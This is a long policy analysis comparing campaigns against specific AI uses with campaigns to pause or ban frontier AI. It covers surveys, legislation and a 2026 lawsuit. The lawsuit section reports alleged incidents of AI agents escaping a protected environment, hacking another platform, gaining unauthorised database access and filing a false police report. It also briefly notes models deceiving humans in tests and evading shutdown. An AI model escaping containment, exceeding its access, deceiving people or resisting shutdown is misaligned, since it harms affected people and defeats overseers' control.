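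A later experiment measured how much accuracy matters. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force preparing to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, and to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. With no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. When people read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled, which implies support of about 13%. The odds rose about tenfold again, implying support of about 61%, when the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake.

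Assuring people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone or the other, although 41% thought death by computer program was less ethical. Many people evidently have a moral objection that they do not describe as a matter of dignity, and most will give it up for a modest gain in accuracy. The experiment may exaggerate how readily they would do so in practice, because respondents had to accept the error rates they were given, and armies rarely publish figures the public could trust.

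Accuracy also affects opinion outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, where information about targeting errors changed opinion in similar ways. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, also found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all the protection of civilians.

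People distinguish between military uses of AI, which is encouraging for a campaign against one of them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six uses, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last was the least popular in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rated it lower than others did, but rated the six uses taken together almost the same. A campaign that turns people against autonomous weapons should therefore not expect them to oppose software that recommends targets to an officer.

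In Good Authority, a political science publication, Kevin Young and Carpenter describe a test on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in which calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. The test addressed critics' frequent claim that the campaign's name frightens people with images from films. Asking about science fiction films before asking about the weapons did not increase opposition overall either, though with roughly 500 people in each half of the sample, the researchers could have missed a shift of a few percentage points. People who had seen many such films were more opposed, and more so if the film questions came first. In an earlier test by Carpenter, the label made no difference to support for a ban campaign but did seem to affect media coverage. The name probably helped to make the weapons a public issue without changing many minds about them.

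### Narrow and broad coalitions

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation took part in two of the seven campaigns. Its narrow alliance against sex robots won no national law on adult robots. But the Take It Down Act, which it supported alongside victims' groups, senators from both parties and large technology companies, passed almost unanimously. The broader alliance was possible because its members only had to agree that nobody should publish a fake nude without consent, even if they disagreed about sex or technology in general.

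A narrow moral alliance can win where the opposition is weak, as Elijah Rising did in Houston. Stop Killer Robots shows that a broad alliance can fail, since it has more than 250 member organisations but Russia could block a mandate regardless of how many joined. Two teenagers and their mothers had more success in Congress, where the politicians they approached could introduce a bill and had no strong reason to refuse.

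People who build or use the technology helped most when the decision-maker depended on them. Google's managers needed the engineers who objected to Project Maven. AI researchers who signed open letters against autonomous weapons brought publicity and expertise, but most had nothing to withhold from an army. Users mattered differently in predictive policing. Once officers had stopped using PredPol, a city could ban it without giving up anything its police wanted.

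Companies' support for a law also depends on who will bear the burden, as X and xAI showed when they responded in opposite ways to the federal and Minnesota laws on fake nudes.

Public sympathy did not stop the Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic after the company refused the government. In a late February 2026 poll by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, 53% of respondents said that AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said that companies should have to give the military full access.

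### Where rules are easy to win and easy to lose

How quickly a campaign can win a rule depends largely on how many people have to agree to it, and often the same people can undo it. A few executives can change a company's policy, so Google was able to give up Project Maven within months and later delete its weapons pledge. A city council needs only a simple majority to pass a ban or, as in New Orleans, to reverse one.

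The EU's AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and enough national governments. The first prohibitions applied almost four years after the Commission proposed the law, and governments used the negotiations to keep their exceptions. But repealing the ban on live facial recognition would now require passing a new law through the same institutions.

The CCW's consensus rule makes a treaty even harder to win. Thirteen years after the parties put autonomous weapons on the agenda, they had not agreed to negotiate a binding one. A treaty would be hard to repeal, though individual governments could leave it, as several planned to leave the landmine treaty.

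A campaign has its best chance when a rule that is hard to undo briefly becomes easy to pass. Opponents of nudify apps had such a chance in 2026, when the Grok scandal coincided with a hurried revision of the EU's AI Act. Nobody can plan for such a coincidence, but a campaign is more likely to benefit from one if it already has a draft text and sponsors.

### Repeal, carve-outs, workarounds and displacement

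A restriction can lose force in four ways, and only repeal always requires someone to oppose it openly. An Austin detective who emails a colleague in the next town for a face search, for example, gets around the restriction without publicly challenging it. The table covers the five campaigns that won a fairly broad restriction or promise.

| Campaign against | Repeal | Carve-out | Workaround | Displacement |
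|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military contracts | Google dropped its weapons pledge | The pledge allowed other military work | None known | Palantir and others took over the work |
| US police facial recognition | Virginia and New Orleans | Pittsburgh exempted other agencies' software | Searches by agencies outside the ban | Specialist vendors still sold to police |
| Biometric surveillance in Europe | None | Three purposes for live use; national security | Police could film first and search later | None clear |
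| Predictive policing | None known | The EU ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality | None known | New patrol software and smaller "hot spots" |
| Nudify apps | None | Purely personal use; partly clothed images | Sites let users tick a box to claim consent | None clear yet |

Houston's ordinance left it legal to sell the same dolls for use elsewhere. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons have prevented it from being written, so they have not needed any of the four methods. Preventing a rule is also a form of backlash, and it is easier than repealing one.

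Each venue seems to have its own weakness. When one company promises to refuse work, its competitors can take it. Police got around city bans because a city is small and its police cooperate daily with agencies the ban does not cover. In the EU, governments obtained exemptions before the law passed, so they had little need to get around it afterwards.

Careful drafting helps against some of these problems. Berkeley's wording closes the main workaround for face searches, and a legislature can define a practice by what it does so that the rule still covers a renamed product. Carve-outs are harder to remedy because they make the conduct legal, while a workaround still exposes its user to a complaint or a lawsuit. Drafting cannot prevent a later majority from repealing a rule.

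### The comparison with landmines

*Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with the landmine campaign it copied. The paper attributes the landmine treaty to strong leadership of a large coalition, publicity about casualties, an argument based on the existing law of war, and access to governments through the United Nations. The newer campaign had most of these advantages, but Horowitz and Macdonald expected it to have more trouble because governments did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, the weapons had no known victims, and armies might find them very useful. By contrast, newer technology had replaced landmines for most purposes by the 1990s.

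The years since 2017 provide a partial test. In September 2026 all 128 CCW parties accepted a description of the weapons, but two months later they still refused to negotiate a binding rule. The lack of a definition was therefore probably not the main obstacle, although some governments may have accepted the description only because it did not bind them. The lack of victims is still a problem for campaigners, because investigators can rarely prove that a weapon killed someone without an operator's approval. The weapons' military usefulness, which Horowitz and Macdonald thought might be the most important difference, has become a larger obstacle because jamming in Ukraine gave armies a new reason to want autonomy.

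The landmine strategy also suits autonomous weapons poorly because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, while a landmine is a recognisable object that causes injuries a surgeon can identify. A missile leaves the same wound whether a person or a program chose the target, so campaigners cannot produce the kind of photographs that made landmines notorious. The dignity argument that Rosert and Sauer recommend does not need such photographs, but the experiments suggest that it will not keep the support of most of the public if the weapons become more accurate. The campaign has moved towards requiring human control, which avoids having to list forbidden weapons.

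Carpenter writes in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* (World Politics Review) that the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed effort, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons had stayed for two conference cycles when the article appeared. A third cycle ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate. In hindsight, staying looks like a mistake, but no government had offered to lead talks elsewhere, as Canada and Norway had for the earlier campaigns.

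Carpenter has also studied an earlier stage. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* introduces a book that asks why some issues attract global attention and others do not. Part of the answer is that a few established organisations make other groups and governments take an issue seriously by supporting it. A post in Duck of Minerva argues that Human Rights Watch signalled it would commit staff and money by publishing a full report on autonomous weapons in 2012. The report also separated the issue from the existing argument about drones.

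This account fits the campaigns against facial recognition in the United States, where the ACLU's affiliates played a similar part. It may also help to explain why the campaign against sex robots, which no major human rights or digital-rights organisation took up, achieved little beyond press coverage. It fits nudify apps less well, since victims' families reached legislators directly. A leading organisation's backing helps to get an issue onto the agenda but is not enough to get a rule adopted: Human Rights Watch has backed a treaty on autonomous weapons for fourteen years, and none has been adopted.

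### Rival explanations

Whether a government wanted the technology explains much of the difference in outcomes, perhaps more than the campaigns' choices do. The great powers want autonomous weapons and have blocked a treaty, British police want live facial recognition and are expanding it, and almost no public body wanted nudify apps. But no government needed sex robots either, and no country banned them. A campaign has one less opponent when the state doesn't want the technology, but legislators still need a reason to act. Demand can also differ between levels of government. American police wanted facial recognition, but about twenty cities banned it because councils could overrule their own police departments.

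Product quality is a second possible explanation for the different outcomes. PredPol lost customers who saw no results, while some users returned to facial recognition as it improved. Quality probably matters mainly because it affects how hard users will fight to keep a tool. It does not predict the outcome when legislators object to a tool's purpose. Nudify apps work well, and lawmakers banned them because of what they do. Quality is also not always independent of the campaign, since activists asked for the review that exposed Operation LASER's flaws.

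Scandals affected when rules were adopted. City councils passed several facial recognition bans soon after the murder of George Floyd, and Grok's fake images led British ministers to bring an existing offence into force. But by the end of November 2026, no binding limit on military AI had followed the strike on the school in Minab. A scandal seems to produce a rule when somebody has already drafted one and the body that must adopt it does not depend on the technology. Campaigners often write the draft, so they play a real part, but a smaller one than they usually claim.

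### How little seven cases can prove

Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Three yes-or-no factors (state demand, a good product and a recent scandal) can combine in eight ways, so seven cases would leave at least one combination unobserved. Adding three more such factors (framing, coalition and venue) raises the number to 64.

The evidence is weak even for state demand, the most persuasive of the three. Suppose that three campaigns count as successes (those against nudify apps, predictive policing and facial recognition in American cities) and that state demand was low for nudify apps, predictive policing and sex robots. Two of the three successes then fall in the low-demand group. If demand had no effect and the successes fell at random among the seven campaigns, at least two would land in that group in 13 of the 35 possible arrangements, or 37% of the time.

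The cases are also not independent, which weakens the evidence further. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing and facial recognition in the same ordinance, during a month of protests, and the campaigns against sex robots and autonomous weapons both borrowed from earlier ones. The number of successes also depends on judgment. Someone who credited the software's poor results, rather than the campaign, for the outcome on predictive policing would count only two successes, one in each group.

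## Campaigns against frontier AI, and what the single-use cases suggest for them

Campaigns against frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, try to stop companies from building a technology, whatever customers would use it for. They first attracted wide attention in 2023. By the end of November 2026, they had famous supporters, and the heads of the largest AI companies had said development should slow down, but no government had adopted a pause or a ban.

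### From the pause letter to the Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against autonomous weapons, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. It asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. No laboratory announced a pause, and Musk incorporated his own AI company that month.

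In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. This was roughly what the letter had asked for, but OpenAI probably had its own reasons, since Altman had criticised the letter and companies usually take a long time to prepare a new model.

The letter also annoyed people fighting existing uses of AI. Timnit Gebru, whose tests of face-analysis software had helped the campaigns against facial recognition, and three co-authors replied that the letter dwelt on imagined future risks and ignored harm companies were already causing.

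PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands that spring, wants a treaty to halt the training of more powerful general models until developers know how to make them safe. Its volunteers protest outside company offices and write to legislators. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model. Its demonstrations have been small, and one of the largest, in London in February 2026, drew a few hundred people.

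ControlAI, a London non-profit, concentrates on briefing politicians. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The governing Labour Party had promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto but had not yet introduced a bill.

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and the public strongly supported their doing so, which makes it a moratorium. More than 100,000 people signed, among them Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In a poll for the institute, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until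 it is proven safe, or ever. That support may not be firm, since opinion in Horowitz's experiments on autonomous weapons moved when people read the other side's arguments. The pollsters did not ask people to weigh a pause against losing a technological lead to China.

### The companies call for a slowdown

The leading companies changed their public position in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and Altman and Musk agreed. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

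Their specific promises were more modest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may discover that a company is being careless, but their presence does not limit how fast it builds. Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress, but thought these required coordination among companies and help from governments.

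Anthropic's history shows why campaigners might not rely on such promises. In 2023 the company pledged to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, arguing that one company's pause would achieve little while competitors carried on. Google's pledge not to build weapons had ended in much the same way.

A joint slowdown also carries a legal risk. Within ten days of the announcements, an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Agreements between rivals to limit output are suspect under competition law, even if the motive is good. A slowdown required by statute would not have this problem.

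### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill that combines a permanent ban with a moratorium. The ban would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, define superintelligence as either of two things:

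- AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.
- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The moratorium would stop the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. The department would monitor models for dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The United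 States would also have to pursue agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who spoke for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

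President Trump is the most important opponent of such measures. That week he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Not every group that worries about superintelligence supported the bill either. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, who praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

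The bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans controlled. Democrats won control in the November elections, but the new members do not take their seats until January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it and persuade their own party, and Trump could still veto it.

### The lawsuit in San Francisco

On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. The four non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), which Congress had not done. The Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders bill seven weeks earlier, but it evidently considered a court-ordered halt compatible with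 a measured approach.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

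Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it hard for the companies to deny that they knew of the danger. But the statements are predictions about AI in general, and a judge will probably want to know what a particular defendant has done that is unlawful.

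A private plaintiff under this law must also have lost money or property because of the practice. The four groups say they had to divert resources from their planned work. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna, so the plaintiffs may meet this requirement. Persuading a court to halt an industry would be much harder. According to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers were sceptical about suing to prevent a forecast catastrophe before this case began. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

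### Transparency laws and the attempts to override them

The frontier AI laws that American states have passed require companies to disclose what they are doing but let them continue. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold.

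New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

The governors of both states rejected stricter versions. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a comparable limit on releases, but Hochul negotiated its removal. Groups that had asked for transparency got most of what they wanted. The laws do not include PauseAI's demand, so they are not a partial victory for it, although incident reports could give its volunteers better evidence.

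Even these modest laws drew well-funded opposition. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. It first targeted Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

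Opponents of the state laws have also tried to override them at the federal level. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Later proposals offered more in return for overriding state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require the leading laboratories to be audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing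 a draft that would override state laws but create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The state laws therefore seem to have given their supporters something to bargain with. Companies dislike complying with different rules in different states, and by 2026 the legislators who wanted to spare them this were offering federal regulation in exchange. A federal power to block models would be stronger than anything in California's law. But an administration that opposed regulation might never use it, and the states would have lost the power to act themselves.

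### What exactly to prohibit

A city council can describe a face search in one sentence, and police officers usually know when they are doing one. Campaigners against frontier AI have not found an equally clear description of what they want to stop.

| Text | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No agreed measure of power |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks | Developers may not know until they have built it |
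| California's SB 53, 2025 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Computing effort is only a proxy for danger |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | May cover models already in use |

A limit on computing operations is the easiest to check, but it becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027, well below the limit. Regulators could lower the limit every year, but it would then apply to more and more companies whose models are no danger to anyone.

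The Sanders bill defines its target by ability, which is closer to what its supporters fear. But "match or exceed" is a low bar for superintelligence, which usually means AI well beyond human ability. Current models already equal most people at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics, and a court would have to decide whether these make up a broad range. The bill would also ban models with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, and researchers have already observed models doing this in tests. Read literally, the bill might outlaw products that millions of people use, although Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs.

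Because general models have many uses, a pause on frontier models might also draw opposition from more groups than a ban on a single application. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition took one tool away from its detectives. A pause would leave today's models in place but delay improvements for programmers, doctors, translators and soldiers at the same time. Each group would also have a case for an exemption. Governments kept national security outside the EU's AI Act, and they would probably ask for the same in a pause. A national security exemption does limited damage to a ban on scanning shoppers, but it could defeat the purpose of a pause, because a military laboratory could lose control of a dangerous model just as a company could.

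### Harm that is mostly forecast

Campaigns that warned of future harm did badly in the single-use cases. Extinction has no past victims who can testify, so opponents of frontier AI have relied on expert opinion, including that of the people who run the companies.

In 2026, campaigns against frontier AI gained actual incidents to cite. The complaint in San Francisco alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. It also alleges that one agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and that another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, which a judge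 or a voter can picture more easily than superintelligence.

These incidents should help to get rules adopted, but perhaps not the rules campaigners want, because lawmakers tend to address only the harm that prompted them to act. An agent's escape is a good argument for stronger containment, faster reporting and liability for damage. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the case for a ban also depends on the claim that escapes by more capable systems would be irreparable.

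### Governments, suppliers and chips

Many governments want the most capable AI for their armies, intelligence services and economies, whereas none needed nudify apps. Frontier AI resembles autonomous weapons in this respect, and the great powers blocked a mandate for a treaty on those weapons in November 2026. Competition with China gives American officials a reason to reject a pause even if they accept that the risk is real, since they may expect China to continue.

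Sanders answers with a Cold War example, Ronald Reagan's negotiation of nuclear limits with Mikhail Gorbachev. Amodei uses the same comparison to defend a limit on the speed of self-improving AI. He argues that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make everyone a lot safer. The comparison offers some hope that rival governments would be willing to agree, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed despite distrusting each other. But an AI limit would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which could be counted, because inspectors cannot see from the outside how capable a model is.

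Inspectors could, however, monitor the training of frontier models by counting chips. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised processors in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Nvidia designs most of these processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. An international limit on large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous drones, since a software update can make a legal drone illegal.

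The small number of suppliers is probably the campaigners' greatest advantage. A police department that lost Amazon's software could buy Clearview's, but only a few companies can build frontier models. A rule that bound them all would leave customers without another supplier for a while. The advantage may not last. US restrictions on chip exports to China since 2022 have encouraged Chinese companies to design their own chips, and better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

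Employees are another source of pressure. Google gave up Project Maven because it needed the engineers who objected, and frontier laboratories depend even more on a small group of researchers. But OpenAI and Anthropic are in the business of building more capable models, so they can't give that up as easily as Google gave up one contract. Researchers also have a reason to stay if they believe that a more careful company should remain at the frontier, and those who resign lose whatever influence they had inside.

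### Protests against earlier technologies

Supporters of a pause often cite older technologies as evidence that societies can refuse something useful. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, listed several in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, including genetically modified (GM) crops, nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering.

The European campaign against GM crops comes closest to a success. Environmental groups and consumers pressured supermarkets, which began to remove GM ingredients from their own products, and the EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. European farmers still grow very few. The mad cow disease scandal of 1996 helped the campaigners, because it had destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. They also won only in some places. American farmers now plant GM varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soybean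 land, and European livestock eat imported GM soybeans. A farmer in France can avoid GM crops whatever farmers do in Iowa, but if an uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, a country that refused to build one would still be exposed to those built elsewhere.

Protests against nuclear power had very different results from country to country. In 1986, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the protests in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. French protesters faced a centralised state that gave them few ways to intervene, and they hardly slowed construction. In the United States and West Germany, opponents used courts and licensing hearings to delay reactors, which made them more expensive. But reactors were also becoming a bad investment because growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis and interest rates rose, so American utilities might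 have cancelled many of their orders without any protests.

Scientists have also paused their own work. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments combining DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg's colleagues were mostly academics who needed public grants, and no company yet earned money from the technique, whereas frontier AI laboratories have investors and customers who want the next model.

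Harrison's estimates of the influence of such protests, including those against Harvard's geoengineering flight, were rough personal judgments. Even accurate estimates would be hard to apply to AI, because Harvard was planning a single research flight from which nobody stood to profit. The estimates also cover only technologies that people resisted, so they cannot show how often protest stops a technology.

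### The case against limiting capability

Some critics think that a pause would be a mistake even if campaigners could win one. Their simplest argument is that people would die because of the delay. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm helped to fund Leading the Future, has said that preventing AI that would have saved lives is comparable to murder. A more careful version of the argument draws on nuclear power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's closure of reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by the coal and gas power stations that replaced them.

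The strength of this argument against a pause depends on how much the pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent 5% of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean three million more deaths. Among eight billion people, reducing the probability of extinction by 0.04 percentage points would save about as many lives in expectation. Anyone who thinks the risk is near Amodei's 25%, and that a year of safety research would reduce it even slightly, should therefore accept the delay, while someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible should reject it.

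The calculation also assumes that a pause would make AI safer, which AI researcher Nora Belrose disputed in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that safety researchers learn most from the newest models and would make less progress without them. She also warned that development might move to less careful countries, and that when the pause ended, companies with stockpiled chips could advance suddenly, leaving regulators less time to react. These are serious objections to a short pause in one country, but they apply less to an international limit that also covered chips, which is much harder to obtain.

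Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think capability is the wrong thing to limit. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that powerful AI will spread through the economy over decades, and that the danger depends mostly on how people deploy it. They would strengthen defences, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them. They think restricting who may build advanced models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and leave everyone dependent on those few being careful. On this view, AI policy should consist mostly of rules for particular uses.

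Their argument is persuasive for harms that need a human user, such as fake nudes or wrongful arrests. It is weaker if a model can cause harm before anyone deploys it. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents escaped from inside the company's own systems, where a rule about customers' uses would not have applied.

### Stepping stones or diversions

People who want to limit general capability disagree about whether bans on single uses help them. Such bans may create laws and coalitions that a broader campaign can build on. The EU's AI Act already listed a few prohibited practices when the Grok scandal broke, so legislators only had to add nudify apps to the list. They could add a dangerous capability in the same way. The nudify ban's duty to guard against foreseeable abuse could also cover models that help people make biological weapons.

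A few organisations have moved from campaigning against single applications to campaigning against frontier AI. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes before it concentrated on superintelligence, and Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, is one of the plaintiffs in San Francisco. The civil liberties groups that led the American campaigns against facial recognition have not yet joined the call for a pause, and many of their members share Gebru's suspicion of it.

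The opposite view is that single-use bans are a diversion. Meta and Google endorsed the Take It Down Act, which required little of them, and kept building more capable models. Legislators who have banned nudify apps can tell voters that they have acted on AI. Campaigns for narrow rules can also be too slow to keep up with the technology. While diplomats discussed autonomous weapons, AI went from labelling photographs to writing software on its own.

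There is little evidence that concern about one kind of harm crowds out concern about another. Gebru had worried that attention to existential risk from AI would distract from present harms, rather than the reverse. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But campaign staff and parliamentary time are more limited than the public's capacity for worry, and nobody has measured how much of either narrow campaigns take from broader ones.

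Amodei's ranking of possible international agreements partly supports each side. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible, followed by testing models before release, and then a speed limit on self-improving AI. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would be difficult to enforce without testing what models can do, so it might well lead to an agreement on testing. It would lead less naturally to a speed limit, because a model can pass every test for forbidden uses and still help its developer build a more capable successor.
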